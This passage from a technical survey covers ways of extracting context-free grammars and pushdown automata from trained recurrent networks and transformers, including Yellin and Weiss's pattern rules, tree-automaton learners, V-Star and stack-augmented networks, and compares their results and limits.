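| L4: (ab)^n (cd)^n | 8 | 2 / 1 | 5 / 5 | correct |
| L5: (abc)^n (def)^n | 10 | 2 / 1 | 7 / 7 | correct |
| L6: (ab or c)^n (de or f)^n | 22 | 9 / 4 | 3 / 16 | wrong |
| L7: Dyck-2 | 24 | 2 / 2 | 11 / 11 | correct |
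| L8: Dyck-3 | 22 | 5 / 4 | 2 / 9 | partly correct |
| L9: Dyck-4 | 30 | 6 / 4 | 5 / 8 | correct |
| L10: Dyck-1 with brackets abcde and vwxyz | 6 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 3 | correct |
| L11: Dyck-1 with brackets (ab or c) and (de or f) | 24 | 6 / 3 | 5 / 12 | wrong |
| L12: alternating brackets | 28 | 2 / 2 | 13 / 13 | correct |
| L13: Dyck-1 with neutral a, b, c | 9 | 6 / 1 | 2 / 2 | correct |
| L14: Dyck-2 with neutral a, b, c | 17 | 5 / 2 | 5 / 7 | correct |
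| L15: Dyck-1 with neutral d and abc | 13 | 6 / 4 | 3 / 6 | wrong |

Yellin and Weiss inspected each grammar, compared it with the one that generated the training data, and judged ten correct, one partly correct and four wrong.

The votes show how far each grammar extrapolates. For a^n b^n, 16 insertions extend a DFA that accepts only ab to about n = 17, whereas the grammar covers every n. For Dyck-4, the votes allow at most 29 insertions of a bracket pair, and each insertion adds one state. A DFA that covers Dyck-4 to depth 3 needs 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 states besides the sink. The DFAs were therefore too small to cover even depth 3 completely, but the grammar recovered from them is correct for unlimited depth.

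#### Where the method failed

L3, L6 and L11 each have alternatives, at least one of which is longer than a single symbol. L* added these alternatives in separate steps. For L3, the seventh DFA contained ef without gh, and the eighth added gh, but the algorithm couldn't combine the two steps into one rule. L2 also has alternatives, but they are single symbols that both lead from the same state to the same state, so L* can probably add them together. A very long counterexample also caused problems for L3 by adding almost 30 states in one step.

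Some possible nestings did not appear often enough in the DFAs for Dyck-3, so the grammar lacked a few productions. It also contained an incorrect production, because one erroneous pattern appeared twice, which was just enough to meet the threshold. A higher threshold removed that production.

The failure on L15 is less clear-cut. The extracted DFAs required a d between every pair of brackets, although d is optional in the target language, and the grammar kept this requirement. (Because of other errors in the DFAs, the grammar also didn't keep the brackets balanced.) Yellin and Weiss don't know where the requirement came from. A few membership queries would show whether the network rejects `()` and accepts `(d)`. If it does, the grammar describes the network correctly on this point, even though it differs from the target language.

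### Which language the grammar describes

Yellin and Weiss give two reasons for extracting a grammar. The first is to understand the network and check whether it is correct. The second is to help classify strings that the network gets wrong. The network's accuracy falls as nesting gets deeper and matching brackets get further apart, but a grammar has no such limit. They say their method can extract the grammar perfectly "even when the RNN does not generalize well".

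A grammar for checking the network has to reproduce the network's mistakes, while a grammar for improving on it has to leave them out. Yellin and Weiss test only whether the recovered grammar matches the intended language, and do not compare it with the network's answers on longer strings.

The GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n in 2018 also accepts a^n b^(n+1) for n above 38. If L* produced a clean sequence up to n = 17 for that network, the method would return a perfect grammar for a^n b^n, but the grammar would not match the network's behaviour from n = 39 onwards.

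The vote threshold also biases the grammar toward the training language. Yellin and Weiss treat both the network's mistakes and artifacts of L* as noise, and the threshold removes both if they are rare. But a network's mistakes are part of the language it accepts. To describe that language, the algorithm would have to run the network on strings that pass through each discarded pattern, and keep the pattern if the network accepts them. Yellin and Weiss propose training several networks and keeping the rules that many of them share. This would make the grammar more reliable as a description of the training language, but less specific to any one network.

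#### Whether the recursion comes from the network

A more fundamental objection is that the recursion comes from the pattern rules. After 16 insertions of ab into ab, the algorithm returns a rule that allows any number of them, because a rule set cannot limit how often a rule applies. Yellin and Weiss acknowledge this, describing their approach as guessing how the sequence continues, which requires assumptions about how it was generated.

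The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose we replaced the network with a different teacher, the 202-state DFA that accepts a^n b^n up to n = 100. Given the same counterexamples, L* would propose the same first 18 DFAs, and the algorithm would return the grammar for every n. This DFA has no recursion, so the grammar's extension beyond n = 100 can't have come from the teacher.

The pattern rules allow many different recursive languages, and the sequence of DFAs determines which one the algorithm returns. If the Dyck-2 network had only counted brackets of each kind, it would have accepted `([)]`, and L* would have produced different DFAs. Recovering the correct grammar is therefore evidence that the network tracks the order of the brackets at the depths L* explored, but the grammar is only a prediction of how the network behaves at greater depths.

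One could test that prediction by training two classifiers on a^n b^n. The first would learn the ordinary language. The training data for the second would label every string with n above 12 as incorrect, making its intended language finite. If both networks learn their tasks, a method that describes the accepted language should return different results for them. Yellin and Weiss's algorithm would probably return the same grammar for both. The second sequence of DFAs would stop growing at n = 12, but by Yellin and Weiss's theorem, the minimal generator of those 12 DFAs is still the recursive rule set. The algorithm does not distinguish between L* running out of time and L* finding no more counterexamples. Making that distinction would be a simple, if imperfect, improvement.

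One could run an already trained network on strings generated from the grammar at increasing depths, and on near misses with one wrong closing bracket. The grammar stops describing the language the network accepts at the depth where the network and the grammar begin to disagree. Yellin and Weiss ran neither test.

The grammar reveals even less about the mechanism inside the network. The method uses the network's internal states only to find counterexamples, and the rest depends on which strings the network accepts. A counter, a stack stored in the digits of a number and a large table would all produce the rule P → aPb if they gave the same answers on the strings L* tested.

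### Languages that no pattern rule set can express

Pattern rule sets can express all the Dyck languages, including versions with regular expressions in place of single brackets. They can also express some other languages, such as the one with alternating brackets. But they can express only context-free languages, so they cannot express a^n b^n c^n or the shuffle of two Dyck-1 languages.

The method also cannot recover some context-free languages. Yellin and Weiss prove this for a^n x b^n, which differs from a^n b^n only in having a marker in the middle. A rule lengthens a string by inserting a piece at a single point. Inserting before the x leaves the number of b's unchanged, and inserting after it leaves the number of a's unchanged, so the two numbers can never grow together. The same argument rules out a^n b a^n, which LSTMs can learn.

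The DFAs for a^n x b^n still grow by a fixed pattern. When the maximum n increases by one, the DFA gains two states and a path that reads axb. This path starts after the last a and ends at the state the old path reaches after the x. However, a rule of type 3 would make the new piece continue with another x. The limitation therefore comes from the rule types, not from L*, and another rule type might remove it.

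Yellin and Weiss state that marked palindromes are also impossible to express. Their method can therefore recover nested brackets, but not this other basic use of a stack.

They also suspect, but do not prove, that pattern rule sets cannot express any context-free language that needs a non-deterministic pushdown automaton. Their example is the language of even-length palindromes of 0s and 1s with no marker at the midpoint. The natural rules would insert 00 or 11 into the middle of 00 or 11. But inserting 00 into 00 gives the join state two transitions for 0, one that continues the first half and one that begins the second, so the rule can never apply. Allowing non-deterministic automata would remove this obstacle, but then the algorithm could not always identify which rule had produced a given step.

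## Learning visibly pushdown grammars from a network's answers

Yellin and Weiss's method has to infer how strings nest from the way a sequence of DFAs grows. Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*, instead specify in advance which symbols open a nested part and which close it. The learner can then treat each string as a tree, and a finite automaton that reads trees can handle any depth of nesting. This lets the method learn some languages that pattern rule sets cannot express. But it assumes the roles of the opening and closing symbols, which matters if the network hasn't learned them.

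### Push, pop and internal symbols

In a visibly pushdown automaton, unlike an ordinary one, the input symbol alone determines whether the automaton pushes, pops or leaves the stack unchanged. The alphabet therefore consists of push, pop and internal symbols, which *V-Star* (Jia and Tan, 2024) refers to as call, return and plain symbols. The control state still affects what the automaton pushes and which state it enters next.

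All visibly pushdown automata that divide the alphabet in the same way therefore have the same stack height after the same prefix. The string alone determines which pop symbol belongs to which push symbol. A string is well-matched if every push symbol has its own later pop symbol and no pop symbol is left over. Only the stack height matters here, so with two kinds of bracket, `([)]` is well-matched because it is two pushes followed by two pops, while `(()` and `())` are ill-matched.

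The visibly pushdown grammars in this work generate only well-matched strings. Their rules take three forms, where c is an internal symbol, a is a push symbol, b is a pop symbol and the L's are non-terminals:

- L → ε
- L → c L1
- L → a L1 b L2

Dyck-1 needs two rules, S → ε and S → (S)S. The language a^n x b^n, which no pattern rule set can express, needs three: S → a S b E, S → x E and E → ε. But a^n b a^n is not visibly pushdown, because the letter a would have to push before the b and pop after it. Palindromes are not visibly pushdown either, as Barbot and colleagues pointed out in a discussion of their paper.

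Like regular languages, and unlike context-free languages in general, visibly pushdown languages that use the same push and pop symbols are closed under intersection and complement. This makes it possible to check an extracted grammar against a specification by intersecting the grammar's language with the complement of the specification and seeing whether any strings are left.

### From strings to trees

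The tree for the empty string is a single leaf, written □. Two rules build all the other trees:

- An internal symbol c followed by a string w becomes a node c with one child, the tree for w.
- A push symbol a and its matching pop symbol b, with w1 between them and w2 after the b, become a node a with two children. The left child is the tree for w1. The right child is a node b, whose only child is the tree for w2.

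With a as the push symbol and b as the pop symbol, the encoding of aabb takes three steps:

1. The first a matches the last b. The string ab lies between them and nothing follows, so the tree is a(tree for ab, b(□)).
2. In ab, there is nothing between the a and the b or after them, so the tree for ab is a(□, b(□)).
3. Putting the second tree into the first gives a(a(□, b(□)), b(□)).

The string abab has the same letters but a different tree, a(□, b(a(□, b(□)))). The left child of a push node holds the nested material, and the right child holds whatever comes afterwards. One recovers the string by reading each node's label before those of its children, and the left subtree before the right, skipping the leaves.

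A finite tree automaton works from the leaves upwards. It gives each node a state that depends only on the node's symbol and its children's states, and it accepts the tree if the top node gets an accepting state. This one recognises the trees for a^n b^n, with n at least 1:

| Node | Children's states | New state |
|---|---|---|
| □ | none | empty |
| b | empty | closing |
| a | empty, closing | balanced |
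| a | balanced, closing | balanced |
| anything else | | sink |

The only accepting state is "balanced". In the tree for aabb, the inner a gets this state from the third row and the outer a gets it from the fourth. In the tree for abab, the first b has a balanced child, so it goes to the sink and the automaton rejects.

A DFA that recognises a^n b^n up to n = 100 needs 201 states besides the sink, whereas this automaton needs only three, however large n is. It can be this small because the encoding pairs each a with its own b in the right child, so the automaton doesn't have to compare the number of a's with the number of b's. An ill-matched string such as aab has no tree under this encoding.

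The automaton's transitions translate directly into grammar rules. When a node labelled a has a left child in state q1 and a right child that consists of b above a tree in state q2, and the automaton gives the node state q, the grammar gets the rule q → a q1 b q2. In this example, the rules are "balanced → a empty b empty", "balanced → a balanced b empty" and "empty → ε". Removing "empty" and renaming "balanced" to P gives P → ab and P → aPb, the same rules that Yellin and Weiss's method recovers.

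### Angluin's algorithm on trees

L* tells states apart by adding different suffixes to a prefix. Its extension to trees, TL*, puts a tree into different contexts, where a context is a larger tree with one gap. The rows of its table are trees, the columns are contexts, and each cell records whether the completed tree is in the language. For a^n b^n, part of the table looks like this:

| Tree | On its own | In a(gap, b(□)) | In a(□, gap) |
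|---|---|---|---|
| □ | ε: no | ab: yes | a: no, not asked |
| b(□) | b: no, not asked | abb: no, not asked | ab: yes |
| tree for ab | ab: yes | aabb: yes | aab: no, not asked |
| tree for aabb | aabb: yes | aaabbb: yes | aaabb: no, not asked |

The last two rows are identical, so TL* treats them as one state. The table therefore has three states, which correspond to "empty", "closing" and "balanced".

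The learner fills in most cells by running the network on the string that the tree spells. But TL* combines trees and contexts freely, so it also produces trees that the encoding never would, such as a(□, □), which spells just a. Barbot and colleagues' learner records "no" for these trees without running the network. It fills in five of the twelve cells in this small table that way.

Once the table is complete, the learner proposes a tree automaton, which it can convert to a grammar, and looks for a string on which the grammar and the network disagree. Barbot and colleagues combine random sampling with an A* search through the network's internal states. A* always continues from the most promising candidate, judged by the distance covered so far and an estimate of the distance remaining. As in the method of Weiss and colleagues, the internal states help to find counterexamples, but the grammar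 depends only on the network's answers.

Barbot and colleagues tested the learner on recurrent networks from the literature and called the results good but preliminary. They had not compared it in practice with algorithms that learn a visibly pushdown automaton directly, such as Malte Isberner's. They expected that these algorithms might need fewer queries for some languages, because the automaton they learn can be smaller. Barbot and colleagues' learner had no public implementation until da Silva and Yovine wrote one, according to their 2026 paper, *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*.

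### Sampling trees instead of searching states

A* search needs access to a recurrent network's internal state, so it can't be used on a transformer, which has no such state, or on a model that only returns answers. In a work-in-progress paper for the 2026 International Conference on Grammatical Inference, da Silva and Yovine replace the search with random sampling. The learner draws random trees and checks whether the proposed automaton gives the right answer for each. This is simpler than search and works for any model that answers yes or no, but it is slower. Franz Mayr and Yovine had done the same for DFAs in 2018, and Weiss compared that approach with her own search through the network's states.

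At the i-th equivalence query, the learner samples

n(i) = (1/η)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

trees, where η is the share of errors that the experimenter will tolerate and δ is the acceptable risk of missing a worse automaton. The formula follows from a short calculation. If an automaton is wrong on more than a share η of trees, the chance that n random trees all miss its errors is below (1 − η)^n, which is at most e^(−ηn). With n(i) trees, this comes to δ/2^i. Adding up the risks for all the queries gives at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which equals δ. With η and δ both at 0.005, the first query takes 1,199 trees and each later one about 139 more.

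The guarantee covers only trees drawn from the same distribution. In the test on a transformer, the maximum tree depth was 5, so the guarantee doesn't extend to more deeply nested strings. An LSTM that counts correctly only up to n = 256 would easily pass such a test. The error rate on well-matched strings can also exceed η, because many random trees spell ill-matched strings. If only a fifth of the sampled trees spelled well-matched strings, an error rate of 0.5% over all trees could mean 2.5% over those.

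The guarantee is also about agreement between the automaton and the answers the learner recorded, including every "no" the learner recorded without running the network. A grammar can therefore meet the guarantee even if the network accepts many ill-matched strings.

### Strings the original learner never tries

To find out how much the learner misses because of those automatic answers, da Silva and Yovine distinguish two kinds of tree that the encoding would not produce. The first kind spells a well-matched string. For example, a(a(b(□), □), b(□)) spells aabb. Recording "no" for this tree loses nothing, because the learner can ask about aabb through its proper tree. The second kind spells an ill-matched string. For example, a(a(□, b(□)), □) spells aab, which has no proper tree, so the original learner cannot find out whether the network accepts it.

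They first added a detector that runs the network on each of these ill-matched strings and logs the answer without changing the table. They then revised the learner to put these answers in the table as well. They kept the automatic "no" for misshapen trees that spell well-matched strings, because otherwise the table would fill with duplicate answers and would separate states that belong together.

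They ran both versions on 18 targets:

| Target | Learner | States in tree automaton | Ill-matched strings tried | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 visibly pushdown languages | both | 1 to 4 | 24,228 | 0 |
| Accepts every string | original | 2 | 684 | 684 |
| | revised | 21 | 33,478 | 33,478 |
| Dyck-1, also with one extra `)` in front | original | 2 | 708 | 134 |
| | revised | 12 | 8,576 | 1,777 |
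| Transformer trained on Dyck-1 | original | 2 | 78 | 33 |
| | revised | 53 | 12,001 | 9,535 |

The 15 languages in the first row come from the paper by Barbot and colleagues and are visibly pushdown by construction, so these targets had to reject every ill-matched string. The zero in that row is therefore a check on the software, not evidence about neural networks. The original learner answers the queries for the 24,228 ill-matched strings itself, and these make up 79% of all its membership queries on these languages.

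The transformer is the only trained network in the table. It reads the whole string in both directions before classifying it. Both versions of the learner recovered the Dyck-1 grammar from it, even though the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 ill-matched strings in the first run and 9,535 of the 12,001 in the second. Of those 9,535, 4,464 had too many closing brackets and 5,071 had too many opening ones.

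These counts prove that the transformer's accepted language is not Dyck-1, since one accepted ill-matched string is enough to show this, but they don't measure its error rate. The learner chooses its queries based on earlier answers, so in the revised version each accepted string can lead it to more strings of the same sort. Several trees can also represent the same string, so the counts may include repeats. Da Silva and Yovine sort the accepted strings only by type, not by how unbalanced they are, so a network that is often off by one bracket could produce totals similar to those of one that barely checks the balance.

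The sorting does help with the target that accepts one extra `)` in front of a Dyck-1 string. All 1,777 accepted ill-matched strings had too many closing brackets, which correctly shows how this target differs from Dyck-1. The transformer showed no such one-sided pattern.

(They also tried a version of the transformer that reads only from left to right, but it rejected every non-empty string in their sample. Both learners returned an automaton with one state.)

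### How much a correct grammar shows

The Dyck-1 grammar is weak evidence that the transformer learned Dyck-1, because the original learner could hardly have returned anything else. The learner runs the network only on well-matched strings, and if the alphabet has one push symbol, one pop symbol and no internal symbols, these are exactly the strings of Dyck-1. It will therefore return Dyck-1 for any network that accepts all the well-matched strings it tries, including a network that accepts every string. In the run on the transformer, at most 58 of the 136 membership queries could have reached the network, and the grammar is based on those.

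The target that accepts every string confirms this. Its alphabet has one internal symbol besides the brackets, and the original learner's result had three rules, exactly the number required in a grammar of all well-matched strings.

The same result would be stronger evidence with two kinds of bracket. Because `([)]` is well-matched, the learner runs the network on it, and it can return the grammar for Dyck-2 only if the network rejects such strings. The grammar would then be evidence that the network tracks the order of the brackets, at least at the depths that the learner explored, but it would not show that the network rejects `(()`. A correct grammar reveals less about the network when the encoding already enforces more of the intended rule, and for Dyck-1 the encoding enforces all of it.

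The original learner would also miss the typical mistake of a drifting counter, which is to accept strings with slightly too many or too few b's, because those strings are ill-matched and it would record "no" for all of them. A deep enough search for counterexamples could reveal that the network rejects a^n b^n for large n, but not which strings it accepts instead.

The original learner's grammar is therefore best understood as describing only the well-matched strings that the network accepts. Extracting such a grammar is reasonable if a separate program has already checked that every input is well-matched. But the grammar is a poor basis for verification, one of the uses that Barbot and colleagues propose. Suppose someone wants to prove that a network never accepts a string with an unclosed bracket. Every visibly pushdown grammar of this kind generates only well-matched strings, so the proof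 would succeed even if the network did accept strings with unclosed brackets.

A direct test would have exposed the problem with little computation. Only 65 of the 2,047 strings of up to ten round brackets are balanced. Running the transformer on all 2,047 would have given its exact error rate on short strings, much like the exhaustive check that Bhattamishra and colleagues ran for Dyck-2.

#### What the revised learner adds

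The revised learner puts the accepted ill-matched strings into its tree automaton, but the conversion to a grammar drops them because the grammar can generate only well-matched strings. On all 18 targets, the grammars from the original and revised learners agreed on every well-matched string in a random sample, though da Silva and Yovine have not proved that this always holds. For the transformer, the revised learner's grammar had 259 rules instead of 2. Most of the 259 were duplicates or rules that no derivation can reach. Describing what the network accepts therefore requires keeping the tree automaton, or at least the list of accepted ill-matched strings.

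The tree automaton is hard to interpret. For the target that accepts everything, it has 21 states and 429 transitions, although a one-state DFA recognises that language. The extra states arise because the revised learner automatically records "no" for misshapen trees that spell well-matched strings. For example, some misshapen trees put each symbol in a single chain down the right-hand side, with at least two a's followed by some b's. For this target, the learner records "no" for such a tree if the numbers of a's and b's are equal and "yes" otherwise. On a chain, a tree automaton can do no more than a DFA, and no DFA can check whether two unbounded counts are equal. So no finite tree automaton matches the recorded answers at every depth. The 21-state automaton is an approximation that passed the random sample, and deeper samples would probably produce a larger one.

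### Where the push and pop symbols come from

All these learners must be given the push and pop symbols in advance. Even for brackets, where the choice is obvious, it comes from the experimenter's knowledge of the intended language, not from the network. A wrong choice can make extraction fail. If a pops and b pushes, aabb is ill-matched, so the learner never queries it. It queries strings such as bbaa, which a network trained on a^n b^n rejects, so the extracted grammar generates nothing. If both letters are internal, every string is well-matched, but every tree is a single chain. The learner then reduces to ordinary L*, which produces ever larger automata without reaching a final one.

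The same requirement applies to learners that ask no queries. *Passive Model Learning of Visibly Deterministic Context-free Grammars* (Muškardin and Burgstaller, 2025) presents a learner that uses a fixed set of strings labelled as correct or incorrect. In the paper's code example, the learner receives 11 short labelled bracket strings, and the user has to specify that `(` is the push symbol. One could apply such a learner to a network by having the network label the strings. The sample could include ill-matched strings, as the one in the code example does, but if the network accepted any of them, no grammar that generates only well-matched strings would fit its labels.

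V-Star infers the push and pop symbols itself. Jia and Tan designed it to recover the input format of a program, such as a JSON parser, from a few valid example strings and from whether the program accepts other strings. It uses a variant of the pumping lemma, which states that every long enough string in a visibly pushdown language can be lengthened by repeating one stretch any number of times, or by repeating two stretches the same number of times, where the first contains a push symbol and the second a pop symbol. If two stretches of an example string can be repeated together in this way, they may mark the beginning and end of a nested part, and V-Star uses such pairs to rule out wrong choices of push and pop symbols.

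Jia and Tan illustrate this with the string agcdcdhbcd. In their example language, ag and hb can be repeated together, which gives agagcdcdhbhbcd and so on. The push and pop symbols could be a and b, g and h, or both pairs, since each choice leads to a visibly pushdown grammar for the same language. V-Star chooses the outermost pair, a and b, and treats g and h as internal. The program's verdicts alone don't determine which symbols make it push and pop, so the recovered stack may differ from the one the program uses. The same would be true of a neural network.

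Once it has the symbols, V-Star learns an automaton with its own adaptation of L*, without going through trees. L* needs a unique smallest automaton to aim for, which a visibly pushdown language doesn't always have. Jia and Tan therefore give each push symbol its own group of states with a single entry point, like a function in a program. This restriction guarantees a unique smallest automaton, and they prove that a polynomial number of queries is enough to learn it. An earlier algorithm by Jakub Michaliszyn and Jan Otop also needs the contents of the teacher's stack, which aren't available from a network until someone has found its stack. Like da Silva and Yovine, Jia and Tan replace equivalence queries with sampling, but they build the test strings from the examples.

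For any visibly pushdown language in which each push symbol always pairs with the same pop symbol, there is a finite set of examples from which V-Star provably learns the language exactly, provided that its equivalence queries are answered correctly. An extension handles push and pop symbols that are several characters long, such as the opening and closing tags in XML. In the paper's tests on formats including JSON, XML and S-expressions (the bracketed notation of Lisp), V-Star was more accurate than earlier tools that learn context-free grammars.

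A parser is an easier target than a trained network because it normally handles nesting correctly at every depth that memory allows and rejects unclosed brackets. V-Star relies on both behaviours. On the GRU that Weiss and colleagues trained on a^n b^n, short tests would still suggest the right push and pop symbols, but repeating a and b together would stop working once the strings were long enough for the GRU to start rejecting correct ones. V-Star, like the learner of Barbot and colleagues, can also only produce a grammar of well-matched strings, so it could not represent the strings with an extra b that this GRU accepts.

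## Extracting pushdown automata from networks with an external stack

With the methods described so far, researchers have to find out whether a network has anything like a stack. Another approach is to give the network an external stack, so that it only has to learn when to push and pop, and researchers can watch it do so. In *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993) connected a recurrent network to an external stack, trained the two together, and converted the result into an ordinary pushdown automaton.

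### A stack with fractional symbols

The recurrent network controls the stack. At each step it receives its previous state, the input symbol and a reading of the top of the stack, and it outputs a new state and an action value between −1 and 1. A positive value pushes the current input symbol, and a negative value pops the stack.

Gradient descent can't train a controller to operate an ordinary stack, because a small change to a weight either leaves a push-or-pop decision unchanged or reverses it. Storing the stack in the digits of one number doesn't help, since a tiny change in the number can change a stored symbol. Sun and colleagues therefore give each symbol on the stack a thickness between 0 and 1. An action of 0.8 pushes a slice of thickness 0.8. An action of −0.5 removes a total thickness of 0.5 from the top, cutting through more than one symbol if necessary. The reading covers the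 top of the stack to a depth of 1 and gives the amount of each symbol in it:

| Action | Stack, bottom first | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Push a, 1.0 | a 1.0 | 1.0 of a |
| Push b, 0.8 | a 1.0, b 0.8 | 0.8 of b, 0.2 of a |
| Pop 0.5 | a 1.0, b 0.3 | 0.3 of b, 0.7 of a |
| Pop 0.5 | a 0.8 | 0.8 of a |

If the first pop were 0.51 instead of 0.5, the next reading would change only slightly, to 0.29 of b and 0.71 of a. One can also treat the thicknesses as probabilities, so that 0.3 of b means a 30% chance that the top symbol is b.

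A single error function trains the controller and its use of the stack, and the training data never specify when to push or pop. Let S be the final value of one chosen state unit and L the total thickness left on the stack. A correct string should end with S = 1 and L = 0, so its error is (1 + L − S)². An incorrect string has an error of (L − S)² if S is greater than L, and no error otherwise. For example, a string that ends with S = 0.9 and L = 0.2 has an error of 0.09 if it is correct and 0.49 if it is incorrect. After training on brackets, the network accepts a string if S − L is above 0.5.

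### From the trained network to a discrete machine

The extraction has four steps:

1. **Round the actions.** Values above 0.5 become a full push, values below −0.5 become a full pop, and anything in between leaves the stack alone. Sun and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference.
2. **Round the controller's states.** They either cluster the states that occur on correctly classified strings or round each unit to a few fixed levels.
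3. **Read off the transitions.** Starting from the initial state and an empty stack, they try every input symbol and record the next state and the action. They repeat this for each new combination of state and top symbol until no more appear.
4. **Reduce the machine.** They treat each combination of input symbol, top symbol and action as a single symbol. This turns the transition diagram into a finite automaton, whose equivalent states they can merge in the usual way.

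Clustering can work on networks with an external stack, though not on a plain network that counts, because the stack stores the unbounded part of the memory and the controller has only a few states to distinguish.

Sun and colleagues applied the method to three languages:

| Language | Training strings | Trained network | Extracted machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 50, with up to 8 symbols | Correct on all strings of up to 20 symbols, but not on longer ones | 4 control states. Correct on the random strings of 50 to 100 symbols that the network got wrong. |
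| 1^n 0^n | 27, plus misclassified strings added over five rounds | Correct on all 2,097,150 strings of up to 20 symbols | 4 control states |
| Marked palindromes | All 363 strings of up to 5 symbols, plus extra copies of correct ones and a few longer ones | 4 mistakes on the 29,523 strings of up to 9 symbols | 7 control states. The rounded network was correct on all 21,523,359 strings of up to 15 symbols. |

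Only the palindromes require a stack, since a counter is enough for balanced brackets and for 1^n 0^n, which is a^n b^n with different letters.

The palindromes were also much harder to learn. The controllers that had worked for the other languages failed, even with hints. Sun and colleagues succeeded with a controller that could learn a separate action for each combination of binary state, input symbol and top symbol. They also trained the network to enter a trap state, a rejecting state it never leaves, as soon as a string could no longer become a palindrome.

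### Why the discrete machine did better

One of the network's four mistakes on palindromes was to reject ababcbaba, where c marks the middle. The discrete machine accepts it:

| Symbol | Network's action | Thickness on network's stack | Discrete action | Symbols on discrete stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 1.00 | push | 1 |
| b | 0.97 | 1.97 | push | 2 |
| a | 0.99 | 2.97 | push | 3 |
| b | 0.99 | 3.96 | push | 4 |
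| c | 0.08 | 4.04 | none | 4 |
| b | −1.00 | 3.04 | pop | 3 |
| a | −0.82 | 2.22 | pop | 2 |
| b | −0.87 | 1.35 | pop | 1 |
| a | −0.28 | 1.08 | pop | 0 |

The network makes the right kind of move at almost every step, but its pops are slightly too small, so parts of old symbols stay on the stack. By the last symbol, the stack reading is 0.65 a and 0.35 leftover b. Because this makes the match less clear, the controller pops only 0.28. Each error distorts the next reading and leads to a larger error. Rounding at every step removes the error before it affects the next reading.

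The discrete machine is therefore better at recognising the intended language but worse at describing the language the network actually accepts. For example, the network rejects ababcbaba, but the machine accepts it. Rounding the steps of a drifting LSTM has the same effect.

The published palindrome machine also contains a correction based on the intended language rather than the rounded network. Sun and colleagues found that the rounded network can leave a trap state, for example on aaacabbcb, but they drew the trap as closed because they knew it should be. The test on 21.5 million strings likewise rejected each string as soon as it reached a trap state.

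### What later designs make readable

*Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (Joulin and Mikolov, 2015) replaced thickness with probabilities. At each step the controller assigns probabilities to pushing and popping, and the stack blends the two results using those probabilities as weights. Suppose the top value is 0.4, with 0.9 below it, and the controller pushes a 1 with probability 0.8 and pops with probability 0.2. The new top is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. This mixing makes the stored values harder to interpret than those in Sun and colleagues' stack, where each slice still belongs to one symbol after a partial push.

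In practice, the choices of trained controllers were often clear enough to follow. Joulin and Mikolov traced a network with two stacks on a^n b^(2n) for n = 6. The first stack grows with each a and shrinks with each b. Near the start of the b's, the network pushes a marker value of 0.56 onto the second stack, then pushes values close to zero until the first stack is empty. It then pops the second stack, and when the marker returns to the top, it correctly predicts that the next symbol is an a. Joulin and Mikolov inspected the stacks on a single string and did not extract a machine, but someone could write down a candidate machine from the trace and test it.

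Rounding the controller's actions also helped on a^n b^m c^(n+m). For networks trained with n + m below 20, it raised the share of tested lengths (up to 60) they got right from 43.3% to 100%.

Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019), in *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, moved the rounding into the network. The network's state units are 0 or 1, its actions are −1, 0 or 1, and its stack holds whole symbols. A transition table read from this network would need little or no further rounding, so it should match the network much more closely than Sun and colleagues' machines did. But Mali and colleagues wrote known transitions of the target automaton into the weights before training, and did not extract a machine afterwards. With the whole automaton programmed in and no training, the network made no mistakes on four languages at n = 960.

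After training on strings of up to 21 symbols, their best network had an error of 0.88% on bracket strings of up to 60 symbols, while their version of Sun and colleagues' network had an error of 29.21%. These comparisons need some caution because the error measure may not be the share of misclassified strings. They also report an error of 97.88% for an LSTM, but guessing would give about 50% if correct and incorrect strings were about equally common, as in their dataset.

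Extraction is harder from the network in *Learning Context-Free Languages with Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (DuSell and Chiang, 2020), which is designed for languages such as palindromes without a marker in the middle. After reading 011, a machine might still be in the first half, with all three symbols on its stack, or it might have passed the middle and matched the two 1s, leaving only the 0. The network's stack keeps a weight for every possibility. The number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with the string's length, but an algorithm that Bernard Lang published in 1974 stores them all in space that grows with the square of that length.

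The network has a pushdown automaton inside it, but not one with fixed transitions. At every step, an LSTM controller computes new weights for all the transitions from its own hidden state. The same input symbol, control state and top symbol can therefore lead to different actions at different times, and extracting the full machine would require extracting the LSTM as well. DuSell and Chiang neither extracted a machine nor showed the contents of the stack. They measured only how well the network predicted the next symbol. (They continued this work in *The Surprising Computational Power of Nondeterministic Stack RNNs* (2022).)

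*Recurrent Neural Network based Counter Automata* (Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández, 2024) describes a network whose controller is itself close to an automaton. The controller's state is a list of probabilities, one for each of 20 control states. A table of weights gives the next state and the stack action for each combination of input symbol, control state and symbol on top of the stack. A penalty during training pushes each entry in the table towards a single choice. The stack uses only one symbol besides the marker at the bottom, so it is a counter.

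Leal Andrés and Lago-Fernández present diagrams of the deterministic automata that their networks converged to for a^n b^n and balanced brackets. They got these automata directly from the trained weights, so they needed no separate extraction procedure. After training on brackets nested up to 13 deep, the networks stayed accurate on much deeper strings. An LSTM of the same size learned faster but did not generalise as well.

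They also trained the networks on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages. For all but one of these, the learned automaton used its stack to reduce the number of control states. A recovered machine's use of its stack is therefore not evidence that the language is non-regular.

### Whether a network uses the stack it has

Extraction from these networks is only informative if the controller relies on the stack and not on its own memory. Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, tested this with a stack designed by Edward Grefenstette and colleagues. It uses thickness, as Sun and colleagues' does, but the controller can push any vector, not just the input symbol. They compared an LSTM controller with a linear one, which has no memory apart from the stack. These are the median accuracies over ten runs, on strings about twice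 as long as those in training:

| Task | Linear, no stack | Linear, with stack | LSTM, no stack | LSTM, with stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | not tested | 100.0% | 68.6% | 71.0% |
| Predict closing brackets of two kinds | 60.5% | 80.3% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Evaluate Boolean formulas | not tested | 91.2% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Choose "has" or "have" | not tested | 68.8% | 88.2% | 88.8% |

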